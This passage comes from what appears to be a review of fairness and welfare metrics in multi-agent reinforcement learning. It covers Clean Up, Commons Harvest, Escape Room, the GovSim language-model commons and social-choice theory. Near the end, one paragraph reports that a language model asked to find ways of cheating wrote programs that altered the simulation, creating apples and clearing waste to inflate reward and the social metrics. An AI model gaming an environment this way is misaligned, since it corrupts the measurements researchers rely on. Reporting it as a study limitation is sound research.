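| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

With two agents, this formula gives an equality score of twice the smaller share. Under the altruism-and-fairness method, the agent that ate less got about 39 per cent of the reward, and the agent that cleaned less did 37 per cent of the cleaning. Under common reward, one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate about 97 per cent of the apples. Total labour was nearly the same in both cases, so C alone would not have shown this difference. The labour scores varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.26 for the altruism-and-fairness method, but both agents cleaned regularly in nine of that method's ten runs and in none of the ten runs with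 a common reward.

Even together, the two equality scores don't show whether the agent that does the work also gets the reward. Scores of 0.06 for reward and 0 for labour would also describe a group in which one agent did all the cleaning and ate nearly all the apples while the other stood idle. That group would be unequal, but neither agent would be living off the other's work. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs to see each agent's labour alongside its own reward.

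The paper also divides reward by labour and treats the result, 1.03 for its own method and 0.64 for common reward, as a measure of how efficiently the agents clean. This reads too much into the ratio, because a group with two part-time harvesters may pick more of the apples that grow than a group with one, however well anyone cleans. And because C counts uses of the cleaning beam, not waste removed, an agent that fires at clean water raises it. Hughes and colleagues avoid that problem by counting waste cells.

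Labour equality is undefined when nobody works, and it has no obvious counterpart in Commons Harvest, where agents cooperate by harvesting less rather than by doing identifiable work. For that game, the paper reports only total reward and equality of reward.

### An index that is meant to identify agents

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, object that the Gini coefficient and similar indices hide which agents are treated unequally. They start from a tolerance τ around the average return R̄, and define each agent's excess as the part of its distance from the average that falls outside the tolerance:

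eᵢ = max(0, |Rᵢ − R̄| − τR̄)

Their index, the Minimum Reallocation of Excess, is half the sum of the differences between each agent's excess eᵢ and the average excess. They describe it as the smallest amount of reward that would have to move between agents to restore near-equality.

The list of excesses shows which agents are far from the average. The index doesn't, because it stays the same when two agents swap returns, just as the Gini coefficient does. A more serious fault is that the index ignores whether an agent is above or below the average. Two agents are always equally far from their average, so their excesses are equal and the index is 0, even for (10, 0). It is also 0 for (2, 2, 0, 0). If one of the richer agents there gives half a unit to one of the poorer, the result is (2, 1.5, 0.5, 0), which is more equal, but with no tolerance the index rises to 0.5. This contradicts Nguyen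 and colleagues' claim that such transfers never raise the index. The index is also 1.5 for both (2, 6, 6, 6) and (4, 4, 4, 8), so it doesn't distinguish an agent left behind from an agent ahead, as an identity-aware index should. Nguyen and colleagues suggest splitting the index into parts above and below the average, which would fix all of these cases.

One training method adds a constraint on an equality index, which is calculated for each episode and then averaged. In Escape Room, the index is the same in every episode whether agents keep fixed roles or rotate them, so the constraint cannot distinguish an agent that always loses from agents that take turns losing.

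Their experiments still show some benefit from the constraint. In one, four agents compete for a single server. A standard algorithm kept the server busy 98 per cent of the time, but the worst-off agent got almost no use of it and the index was 17.6. With the constraint, the index fell to 10.5 and the most favoured agent's share of the server's time fell from 0.83 to 0.61, while the server was still busy 95 per cent of the time. The worst-off agent's share rose only to 0.03. Agents that acted at random had a far better index than either, 0.06, because the server was busy only 16 per cent of the time and there was little to share unequally, so this measure too can be good when every agent gets little.

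### Language models sharing a commons

Researchers now run commons games with language models, which discuss and decide in words and need no training on the game's rewards. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced the best-known test, GovSim. In its fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches and then talk. The fish left in the lake double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

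Piatti and colleagues repeat the 2017 argument against relying on a single number, and report six:

- survival time, the number of months before the collapse
- survival rate, the proportion of runs that last all twelve months
- gain, the amount each agent collects
- efficiency, the total catch as a proportion of 600 tons, which is 50 tons a month for a year
- equality, by the 2017 formula
- over-usage, the proportion of individual catches above a sustainable limit

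Survival time replaces the 2017 sustainability metric and improves on it, because it depends on the resource itself and so needs no convention for an agent that catches nothing. Even a group that empties the lake in the first month scores 16.7 per cent on efficiency, because it has caught 100 tons. Efficiency also reaches 100 per cent slightly below the best possible catch. A group that took 50 tons a month for eleven months and all 100 in the last would catch 650 tons, which the formula still counts as 100 per cent.

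As written, the over-usage formula compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group, so five agents could take 20 tons each, destroy the stock in a month and record no over-usage. At most one agent in five could exceed that limit in a first-month collapse, so a model whose runs all ended that way could score no more than 20 per cent. One such model scored 38.7 per cent, so the published figures probably use a stricter limit for each agent.

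GovSim also gives a clear example of agents that were equal but poor, using models that were current in 2024. Claude 3 Haiku exhausted the resource in the first month of every run and collected 20 units per agent, while GPT-4o sustained it for 9.3 months on average and collected 66. Yet their equality scores were similar, at 91.0 and 94.4 per cent, with overlapping margins of error of over 3 points each. Llama-3-8B exhausted the resource as fast as Claude 3 Haiku and collected the same amount, but its equality score was 57.3 per cent. The score therefore measures how evenly the agents divided what they collected, not whether they could have avoided exhausting the resource.

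When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to a group of four established GPT-4o agents, equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 per cent. This figure doesn't show whether the newcomer took more than the others or they shut it out, which only the record of individual catches can show.

Later studies keep different parts of this set. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) uses all six metrics. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) names survival time and efficiency as its key metrics, neither of which measures equality. The study still accounts for the worst-off agent, because a run counts as a collapse as soon as one agent starves. Its efficiency metric averages the ratio of each round's harvest to the best sustainable harvest. This ratio has no cap, so a group that took double the sustainable amount in one round and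 nothing in the next would average a perfect 1.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one agent has more power than the rest. The paper reports an equality metric and also over-usage per head, separately for the dominant agent and its subordinates, because the group's figure cannot show who is taking too much. Wherever agents have distinct roles, this is a simple way to make up for the Gini coefficient's failure to identify which agents get more.

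*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead merges five of the GovSim metrics into one score, with a weight of 2/8 each for survival time, survival rate and over-usage, and 1/8 each for gain and equality. A group that wiped out its resource at once but shared it as evenly as Claude 3 Haiku did would earn about 0.11 points, out of a possible 1, for equality alone. A rise in equality also counts exactly as much as a rise of the same size in normalised gain. A single score is convenient for ranking models, but it is what GovSim's metrics, like those of 2017, were meant to replace.

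## When have these measures disagreed about the same agents?

The measures have disagreed since researchers first used them together. In the 2017 study that introduced Commons Harvest, agents that learned to attack one another raised the group's total reward and sustainability but lowered its peace. In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues found that one of the most productive groups in Clean Up had a member that earned nothing. Some disagreements of this kind don't force a choice between values, because the agents have just failed to learn a way to achieve both.

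### Twelve agents and a beam

Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents on an open map and let each learn from its own reward alone. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents did well without much skill. At the start, they wandered at random and ate any apples they came across, and total reward was already close to its peak. They found no use for the beam and gradually stopped firing it, so the peace measure rose.

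The agents then learned to head straight for the densest patches, and became so good at harvesting that, at the worst point, they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. They were collecting less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Fighting had not yet broken out, so the group was peaceful even though its harvest was low.

From about episode 1,500, the agents learned to hit rivals with the beam to keep them away from apples when apples were scarce. They later fired when apples were more plentiful too. The time-outs from these hits left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back. Total reward and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, while peace fell steadily. In a control experiment without the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

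Whether this is a conflict of values depends on what a time-out represents. If it matters only because the target misses some apples, the returns already include that loss, and the mature group is at least as well off in total as the wandering one. If it represents something bad in itself, such as driving a fisherman off a lake, the total leaves out a harm that the peace measure includes. In Hughes and colleagues' later version of the game, a hit subtracts 50 from the target's reward, so the total includes the harm directly.

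Perolat and colleagues also mixed trained policies that fired the beam with others that didn't, in different proportions. Late in training, the agents that fired earned more on average than those that didn't, whatever the mix, so any agent did best to fire. But the group's average reward, and therefore its total, was highest when seven agents did not fire and the rest did, even though those seven earned less on average than the others. Once more than five agents had given up the beam, a further agent giving it up helped those still firing and hurt the others that had stopped, so Pareto dominance cannot rank the outcomes before and after the change.

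In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire a beam. It used the beam to keep the others out of a small territory, where it harvested without exhausting the apples and collected more than they did. The other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map. Keeping the others out produced both the sustainable harvest and the inequality. The experiment compares agents in the same group, so it doesn't show whether the eleven would have done better if no agent had been able to fire.

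When all twelve agents could fire, inequality depended heavily on the layout of the map. Perolat and colleagues built maps with walled regions and found more inequality when each region had a single entrance than when it had several or when there were no walls. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but the inequality persisted if one region had denser apples.

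### The same agents under four measures

Mohamed and colleagues compared three ways of making agents take others' rewards into account. Benevolent agents add a multiple of the others' recent average reward to their own. Fixed-ratio agents weigh their own and the others' rewards in a set proportion. Inequity-averse agents lose reward when they are ahead of or behind the others. Some versions of each use the other agents' true rewards. Other versions estimate those rewards by learning a model of their own reward and applying it to what they observe the other agents do. The baseline was plain learners, which are trained only on their own reward.

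The researchers selected settings once by total reward and once by Nash welfare, then trained agents with the selected settings on new seeds. They had 108 candidate settings for Clean Up with five agents. They scored each by its mean across the tuning seeds minus one standard deviation, which favours settings that work on every seed over those with one lucky run. They averaged each agent's return over the last 20,000 steps of a run before calculating the final measures, so that agents that took turns at the river would count as equal.

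One version of Nash welfare adds 1 to each return before taking the geometric mean, then subtracts 1 from the result, so an agent with a return of 0 lowers the score without reducing it to 0. In one three-agent group with average returns of 585, 425 and 0, this version gave 62, while an ordinary geometric mean would be 0.

The table compares pairs of groups in five-agent Clean Up. The benevolent and fixed-ratio agents observe true rewards, while the inequity-averse agents estimate rewards and also predict what each agent will earn next.

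| Pair | Higher total | Higher lowest return | Higher Nash welfare | Pareto dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent and inequity-averse | Benevolent (1,530 to 1,353) | Inequity-averse (251.5 to 0) | Inequity-averse (270 to 70) | Neither |
| Fixed-ratio and inequity-averse | Fixed-ratio (1,405 to 1,353) | Inequity-averse (251.5 to 5) | Inequity-averse (270 to 65) | Neither |
| Benevolent and plain | Benevolent (1,530 to 248) | Plain (5 to 0) | Benevolent (70 to 37) | Neither |
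| Inequity-averse and plain | Inequity-averse (1,353 to 248) | Inequity-averse (251.5 to 5) | Inequity-averse (270 to 37) | Inequity-averse |

In the benevolent group, the richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning. The two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing. In the inequity-averse group, every agent ate about a fifth of the apples. The cleaning was split slightly less evenly, with the two lowest earners doing 51 per cent of it, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split.

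These figures show that neither group dominates the other. The richest agent in the benevolent group had a third of 1,530 apples, or 510. In the inequity-averse group, the poorest agent had 251.5 and the three between it and the richest had at least that many each, so the richest had at most 1,353 − 4 × 251.5 = 347. The richest agent therefore had at least 160 fewer apples in the inequity-averse group than in the benevolent one, while the poorest had about 250 more. Sorting the returns doesn't change this result, because the comparison already matches richest with richest and poorest with poorest.

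The look-ahead seems to have made equal sharing compatible with a large harvest. An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing recently, so an agent averse to being ahead is penalized for eating, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner too. With true rewards and a strong penalty on being ahead, the agents harvested nothing in any tuning run. Crediting the cleaner with its expected apples removes most of the apparent gap. Mohamed and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but adding the look-ahead to the agents that estimate rewards doubled their total.

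### How firm is the disagreement?

With five agents, the inequity-averse group produced about 12 per cent less than the benevolent one (1,353 ± 93 against 1,530 ± 289, with 95 per cent intervals), but the benevolent group's total varied a great deal between seeds. If the runs are independent, the difference of 177 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The difference in the lowest return is unlikely to be chance, so the evidence that equality helped the poorest agent is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced the total.

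Tuning for total reward would not have selected the benevolent agents either. In an appendix, Mohamed and colleagues report that the setting with the highest total across all candidates belonged to the fixed-ratio agents. With that setting, the agents produced 1,405 apples on the new seeds, only 52 more than the inequity-averse group. Among the five-agent groups that could see the whole Clean Up map, the highest total, 1,710 ± 499, came from fixed-ratio agents whose setting the researchers had chosen by Nash welfare. One agent in that group got nothing, and the group's Nash welfare was 61. A group's score on three tuning seeds is thus a poor guide to which group will score highest on the same criterion later.

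With seven agents the disagreement is much clearer. The table gives the average returns from the poorest agent to the richest.

| Learners | Returns, poorest to richest | Total | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | 0, 0, 401, 541, 545, 555, 568 | **2,609** | 80 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 34, 64, 285, 352, 383, 409, 426 | 1,953 | **199** |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | **116**, 142, 150, 155, 162, 166, 178 | 1,069 | 151 |
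| Plain | 5, 31, 47, 49, 51, 60, 70 | 313 | 34 |

The first group has the highest total, the second the highest Nash welfare and the third the highest minimum. None of these three dominates another, because in each comparison the two poorest agents do better in one group and the other five in the other. The second and third groups both dominate the plain learners. The first does not, although it produces eight times as much, because its two poorest agents earned 5 and 31 as plain learners and now get nothing. (The 5 is too small and variable to mean much, but the 31 is a larger loss.)

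With three agents, benevolence raised the total reward but lowered Nash welfare. Plain learners earned 172, 153 and 48, for a total of 373 and a Nash welfare of 105. Benevolent agents with true rewards earned 585, 425 and 0, for a total of 1,010 and a Nash welfare of 62.

### Where Nash welfare misleads

In Commons Harvest, with seven agents and episodes of 1,000 steps, Nash welfare and total reward rank the groups quite differently, and Nash welfare is not always the better measure.

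| Learners | Total | Lowest return | Nash welfare | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-ratio, true rewards | **744** | 3.2 | 26.5 | **349** |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 195 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 416 | 8.5 | 35.9 | 195 |
| Own reward only, rescaled | 302 | **31.2** | **42.0** | 108 |
| Plain | 211 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 46 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 0.2 | 88 |

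Benevolent agents with true rewards tripled the plain learners' total, but one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. The other six averaged about 16 each, compared with 30 for the plain learners. Nash welfare reflects the loss to those six, but total reward and sustainability do not.

However, the group with the highest Nash welfare was a control whose agents take no account of other agents. They learn from their own reward multiplied by a constant, which changes the learning process without giving them any reason to share. They beat the plain learners on all four measures. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that high Nash welfare in this game is not evidence of a social preference. This correctly limits what a researcher can infer about the agents' motives, but the control's outcome was still more balanced than most of the others.

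Selecting by Nash welfare also gave disappointing results for agents that add estimated rewards to their own. For the inequity-averse version with look-ahead, selecting by total gave 271 apples with a lowest return of 0.3, while selecting by Nash welfare gave 209 apples with a lowest return of 27. The second group is hard to distinguish from the plain learners, who produced 211, because selecting by Nash welfare had led to a setting where caring about others made almost no difference. Mohamed and colleagues call this the measure's failure mode. A defender could answer that Nash welfare is meant to favour trades like this one, which gives up 62 apples to raise the poorest agent from almost nothing to 27. Still, this method would not find agents that restrain themselves so that apples can regrow.

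A more serious fault is that the Nash welfare formula treats any negative return in this game as 0, so an agent that lost hundreds counts the same as one that earned nothing. Benevolent agents that add other agents' estimated rewards to their own averaged a total of −1,604, because on some seeds they fired the beam at one another. Their average Nash welfare was 15.0, almost the same as the 15.2 scored by the inequity-averse group with a total of 271.

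The sustainability metric fails in a similar way in the last row of the table. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended up shooting one another or hardly harvesting, yet their sustainability score was nearly twice that of the plain learners. This happened because the metric ignores penalties and the agents ate their few apples later.

### The same agents always pay

In Escape Room with five agents, each group that learned to escape reliably had the same three of its agents at the lever in every episode. These groups have a total reward of 17, compared with about 0 for the plain learners, which stay put. But their lowest individual reward is −1, compared with about 0 for the plain learners, so neither outcome Pareto-dominates the other.

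Nash welfare ranks the two outcomes in the same order as total reward here, but the ranking depends on how the measure handles negative returns. Because returns can be negative in this game, Mohamed and colleagues add 5 to each before applying their usual formula, which adds 1 more. Escaping then scores 6.96 and staying put scores 5. A plain geometric mean with 1.2 added to each return would reverse the ranking, because the agents at −1 would count as only 0.2.

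To spread the burden, the researchers gave each agent a ledger, a running average of its estimates of what every agent earned in recent episodes. An agent that has been ahead of the others gets less credit for further gains, so it has less reason to go to the door. The ledger takes effect only once some agent has begun to earn a reasonable amount, because discounting the first successes prevented cooperation from forming.

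With the ledger, one inequity-averse group shared the lever on all eight seeds. Its poorest agent's reward rose from −1 to 1.27 per episode and Nash welfare rose from 6.96 to 7.50, while total reward fell from 17 to about 13. Across the group sizes and learners tested, groups with a ledger reached 69 to 80 per cent of the best total because they shared.

That cost comes from poor coordination, not from fairness. The door opens without waste only if exactly three agents go to the lever, and these agents made their choices independently. Each pulled the lever on the first step with probability 0.35, so the chance of exactly three pullers was

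10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18

which matches the observed proportion. Better information about the past didn't help. When the researchers replaced the private ledgers with one accurate record shared by all the agents, the total hardly changed. The agents knew who had paid before but had no way of agreeing on who should pay this time. Perfect rotation would have kept the full 17.

### Giving a language model more than the reward

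The measures can also inform the design of policies. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write the agents' policies as Python programs. The model wrote a program, ten agents all ran it together, and the model used the results to revise it. This cycle ran three times. In one condition, the model received the previous program and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a short definition of each. Gallego told the model in both conditions to maximise reward per agent, so the social metrics were not targets.

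The two games were Clean Up, in a version where each use of the cleaning beam reduces the agent's reward by 1, and Gathering, where apples always grow back 25 steps after an agent eats them. The table shows the average results for two models.

| Game and model | Reward per step, reward only | Reward per step, with metrics | Equality, reward only | Equality, with metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
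| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Clean Up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Clean Up, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The extra metrics did not lower the average total in any of the four cases, and in Clean Up they went with a rise of 20 per cent for one model and 54 per cent for the other. Equality rose or stayed the same. (The negative value arises because agents that clean can end up with negative returns.)

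Gallego's explanation is that reward alone does not show the model what went wrong. A Clean Up group can do badly because too few agents clean or because too many do, and the average reward may be the same either way. The other metrics help to distinguish these cases, since too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. The programs fit this account. One program produced with reward alone let only four of the ten agents clean, each at a fixed level of pollution. Another, produced with the metrics, sent more agents to the river as pollution rose and moved them to where the beam would clear the most waste. The metrics made little difference in Gathering, where there is no such ambiguity.

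These results warrant caution because each condition had only three independent runs, and the ranges overlap. For Gemini in Clean Up, reward per step ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 without the metrics and from 1.44 to 3.49 with them. Claude's results in Gathering ranged from 1.60 to 4.58 with the metrics, and the lowest was far below any of its results without the metrics. The "efficiency" metric also adds no information, because with ten agents and 1,000 steps it equals the average reward divided by 100. Showing the model only some of the metrics would help establish which ones matter, but Gallego leaves that to later work.

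The study also makes it easy for the measures to agree, because one author writes the program for all the agents, so no agent is learning to protect its own share. Even here, equality can favour the wrong program. In Clean Up, a simple hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple and never cleans had an equality of 0.61, higher than any of the Clean Up averages in the table, and a reward per step of 0.10.

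### Conflicts of value and failures to learn

The measures disagree less often than these examples might suggest. When Mohamed and colleagues plotted all their Clean Up settings, total reward and Nash welfare mostly rose together, because when the harvest wasn't large, usually no agent ate any apples. The measures diverged only when the total exceeded about 800 apples with three agents and 1,000 with five. With five agents, tuning for total reward and tuning for Nash welfare selected different settings for only 5 of 21 learners.

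When a group is doing badly, another outcome is often better on every measure. In five-agent Clean Up, the poorest inequity-averse agent earned 251.5 on average, more than all five plain learners combined. When Xu and colleagues compared sums with logarithms, the logarithmic agents had both a higher total and more equal returns. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tested objectives that give extra weight to agents with low returns. In Commons Harvest, these objectives produced slightly more apples and a lower Gini coefficient than their baselines. In Clean Up, the gain in apples was minimal.

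Doing better on both total and equality does not guarantee Pareto dominance, because the richest agent may lose. Lee and colleagues compared three algorithms in Harvest. Their own had the highest total, MAPPO had the lowest Gini coefficient, and QMIX was worse than both on each measure. To rank the first two, they multiplied the total by equality, measured as one minus the Gini coefficient, which put their own algorithm first. They call the product a "Sustainability Index", although it does not depend on when agents collect their rewards. The index assumes that a one per cent rise in the total makes up for a one per cent fall in equality.

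The measures can also agree and still be misleading. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of cheating, it wrote programs that altered the simulation, for instance by clearing the waste or creating apples at every step. Some of these programs raised both reward and the social metrics.

When two measures conflict, the group could sometimes have satisfied both. Agents could do this in Escape Room by rotating roles, and also in Clean Up, where they differ only in what they have learned. If a researcher shuffled the seven policies of the most productive Clean Up group among its seven agents before each episode, each agent would average 2,609 / 7, or about 373 apples, more than twice what the richest inequity-averse agent earned. The conflict between a large harvest and an equal one arises because training gave each agent a fixed role, not because the game requires it.

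Shuffling policies does not help if the agents differ or if each needs something in every episode. Kim and Sycara trained four agents in a version of Harvest where two start near the apples and two start further away. When all four learned from the collective objective, they avoided depleting the apples, but the two nearer agents earned more reward. Kim and Sycara's own method brought all four to similar returns. If the starting positions represent something permanent, such as the location of each robot's depot, exchanging policies will not remove the advantage.

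A designer in that position has to decide how much total reward to give up for the agents with least. The seven-agent results in Clean Up show that the loss can be large when roles are fixed. If the designer chooses the group with the highest minimum reward over the most productive group, the two poorest agents gain 258 apples between them and the other five lose about 1,800, or about seven apples lost for each one gained.

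## When can different agents' rewards be added up?

Different agents' rewards can be added up only if a unit of reward counts for the same amount whichever agent receives it. The definition of a Markov game does not guarantee this, since each agent has its own reward function. Doubling one agent's rewards gives no agent a reason to act differently. The same outcomes also remain Pareto efficient, because Pareto efficiency compares each agent's return only with that agent's own return in other outcomes. But a different outcome may now have the highest total reward.

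### Doubling one agent's rewards

Suppose two agents can reach two outcomes, with return vectors (6, 1) and (3, 3). The table shows how three measures rank these outcomes when the second agent's rewards are multiplied by 2 and by 10.

| Measure | (6, 1) and (3, 3) | Doubled: (6, 2) and (3, 6) | Times ten: (6, 10) and (3, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | **7**, 6 | 8, **9** | 16, **33** |
| Product | 6, **9** | 12, **18** | 60, **90** |
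| Lowest return | 1, **3** | 2, **3** | **6**, 3 |

The ranking of the two outcomes by total reverses once the multiplier exceeds 1.5, and their ranking by minimum reverses once it exceeds 3. The second outcome's product is always 1.5 times the first's, because the multiplier appears in both products and cancels. Neither outcome dominates the other in any column.

We cannot tell from the agents' behaviour which units are right for their rewards. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) considers changes that replace each payoff with some function of itself. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive constant leaves all best responses unchanged in every game, and so does adding an amount that depends only on what the other players do. Tewolde proves that only these two changes and their combinations do this in every game.

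If the amount added to an agent's reward depends on the other agents' actions, it can change which outcomes are Pareto efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, suppose each player gets an extra 4 whenever the other defects. Defecting is still the better reply to either action, but mutual defection now gives (5, 5) and dominates every other outcome, including mutual cooperation at (3, 3). Multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive constant, or adding the same amount in every outcome, never changes which outcomes are efficient.

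Units also affect how harmful selfish behaviour appears. A common measure of that harm, the price of anarchy, divides the best feasible welfare by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a two-player game in which the best total payoff is 6 and the equilibrium total is 4, a ratio of 1.5. Tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged but raises the ratio to 1.625. If welfare is the product of the payoffs instead of their sum, the ratio is 2.25 in both cases. An engineer who redesigns a system to lower the ratio of totals may therefore choose a different design depending on the units.

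These results concern the game itself, but the scale of rewards can still affect learning. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, took pairs of agents that already cooperated, multiplied all rewards by a constant and trained them further. In one common design, the part of the network that estimates future reward can alter features that the policy also uses. Agents with this design were more likely to stop cooperating at larger multipliers, though this depended on the optimiser. Preventing the estimator from altering the shared features made the agents much more robust. Hao and colleagues still measured returns in the original units, which is right when rewards are rescaled only to help training.

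### What each kind of comparison permits

Between 1970 and 1980, the economists Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts worked out which rules for ranking outcomes are consistent with each assumption about comparability. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) restates these results for engineers in terms of costs. They also hold for returns, with the signs reversed.

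Weak Pareto requires the group's ranking to place one outcome above another if every agent gets a higher return in the first. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two outcomes to depend only on the agents' returns in those two. Together with a technical condition, continuity, these imply that a single function of the return vector ranks all outcomes. A designer may add anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same when agents swap returns.

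The level of comparability then says which changes to the numbers carry no information and so must leave the ranking alone.

| What can be compared across agents | Changes that must not matter | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Levels only | The same increasing function applied to every return | Lowest return |
| Units only | One multiplier for all agents, a separate constant added for each | Weighted sum |
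| Units and zero | One multiplier and one constant for all agents | Mean plus an inequality term |
| Nothing | A separate multiplier and constant for each agent | None, or a product of gains over a benchmark |

If only levels are comparable, a designer can say that one agent is worse off than another but not by how much. Squaring every return turns (6, 1) and (4, 4) into (36, 1) and (16, 16), which reverses the order of the totals but not of the minimums. Squaring also preserves the order of the highest returns, so Shilov and colleagues note that the result also needs a mild equity condition.

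With common units, a designer can say that one agent's gain exceeds another's loss, even without knowing which of them is better off. Adding 100 to all of one agent's returns raises every total by 100 and leaves their ranking unchanged. But it can change which agent has the lowest return, so the designer can no longer rank by the minimum return. Weak Pareto and independence allow a sum that weights agents unequally, and adding anonymity makes the weights equal. Without anonymity, the designer can choose the weights, and as *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) points out, a plain sum can represent any weighted sum if each agent's rewards are first multiplied by its weight.

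If agents' returns share a common zero as well as common units, a rule for combining them can also take inequality into account. One such rule takes the mean return and adds a fraction γ of the lowest return minus the mean, a difference that is negative whenever returns differ. For the earlier outcomes (12, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4), this rule selects the first if γ is below 3/7, the second if γ is between 3/7 and 1/2, and the third if γ is above 1/2. Greater comparability therefore allows more rules besides the plain total.

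When rewards can't be compared between agents at all, the two conditions rule out almost every way of ranking outcomes. If an agent gets 6 in one outcome and 3 in another, dividing by 3 and subtracting 1 turns these rewards into 1 and 0, and other constants would turn them into any other pair of numbers in the same order. A ranking of two outcomes can therefore depend only on which agents prefer which outcome, as in a vote. Majority voting is the obvious rule, but with three outcomes it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

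Shilov and colleagues conclude that no rule meets the conditions, and *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), which applies the theory to cuts in electricity generation, reports the same result. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a rule that copies one agent's own ranking satisfies both conditions without comparing agents. Arrow's impossibility theorem for orderings, as *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) states it, excludes such a rule by also requiring that no agent be a dictator. Requiring anonymity would exclude it too.

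If the ranking may also depend on one fixed benchmark outcome that is worse for every agent, it can use the product of the agents' gains over that benchmark. The ratio between an agent's gains in two outcomes doesn't depend on the units or zero point of its rewards, so neither does the ranking. With a benchmark of (0, 0), moving from (6, 1) to (3, 3) halves the first agent's gain and triples the second's, so the product rises from 6 to 9.

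The choice of benchmark matters as much for a product of gains as the choice of units does for a sum. If the benchmark is (2, 0), the gains are (4, 1) and (1, 3), and the first outcome has the higher product. Small changes to the formula can also make the ranking depend on units again. The Nash welfare formula that Mohamed and colleagues use adds 1 to each return, and that 1 is in units of reward. The formula ranks (8, 0) above (2, 1), since 9 × 1 is more than 3 × 2. If the second agent's rewards are multiplied by ten, the formula ranks (2, 10) above (8, 0), since 3 × 11 is more than 9 × 1.

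Comparability also limits what a researcher can say about the size of a difference. Shilov and colleagues show that if agents have common units but no fixed zero, ratios between differences are meaningful but percentages of a total are not. In open Commons Harvest, a partial exchange of rewards scored 393, against 420 for common reward. That is 93.6 per cent, just short of Guo and colleagues' 95 per cent threshold. Adding a fixed bonus of 1,000 to every total would have raised the ratio to 98.1 per cent, enough to pass. Measured from the selfish agents' total of 67, partial exchange achieved 92 per cent of the improvement that common reward did, and the bonus would not change that figure. The original percentage is legitimate here because counts of apples have a natural zero, but many reward functions include penalties and bonuses that make zero arbitrary.

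### Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open

John Harsanyi, who also devised the argument from an impartial observer, offered a second argument for adding up utilities that involves no draw for positions. d’Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, set it out. Each individual has a utility function and ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, and so does a moral observer who judges for the group. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the observer is too. It follows that the observer's utility is

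W = β₁U₁ + β₂U₂ + … + βₙUₙ + γ

for some weights βᵢ and a constant γ.

The condition on indifference means that the observer's utility can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. A coin toss between two prospects gives each individual, and the observer, a utility halfway between those of the two prospects. Unequal mixtures give the corresponding weighted averages. The function from the individuals' utilities to the observer's therefore preserves averages, which makes it a weighted sum plus a constant.

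Reinforcement learning agents fit the theorem's description of individuals unusually well, since designers build them to maximise expected return. The assumption that the observer also maximises expected utility is more open to dispute. Suppose two outcomes, which give two agents returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10), are equally good. Under this assumption, tossing a coin between them is as good as choosing either one. A designer who thinks the coin toss is better, because it gives both agents a chance, rejects the assumption. Ranking joint policies by the product of expected returns also violates it, since the coin toss scores 5 × 5 = 25 and each outcome alone scores 0.

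Even a designer who accepts every assumption doesn't yet know the weights. d'Aspremont and Mongin review three difficulties. The weights might be negative, unless a stronger Pareto condition requires the observer to prefer any prospect that is better for someone and worse for no one. They might not be unique if two individuals' utilities always move together, but a condition that lets each individual's utility vary separately solves this. The third difficulty, which Sen raised in 1986, is more serious because the weights depend on which utility functions are used to represent the individuals' preferences. If U₂ represents the second individual's preferences, so does 2U₂, and replacing U₂ with 2U₂ halves β₂. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes the scale of each utility function.

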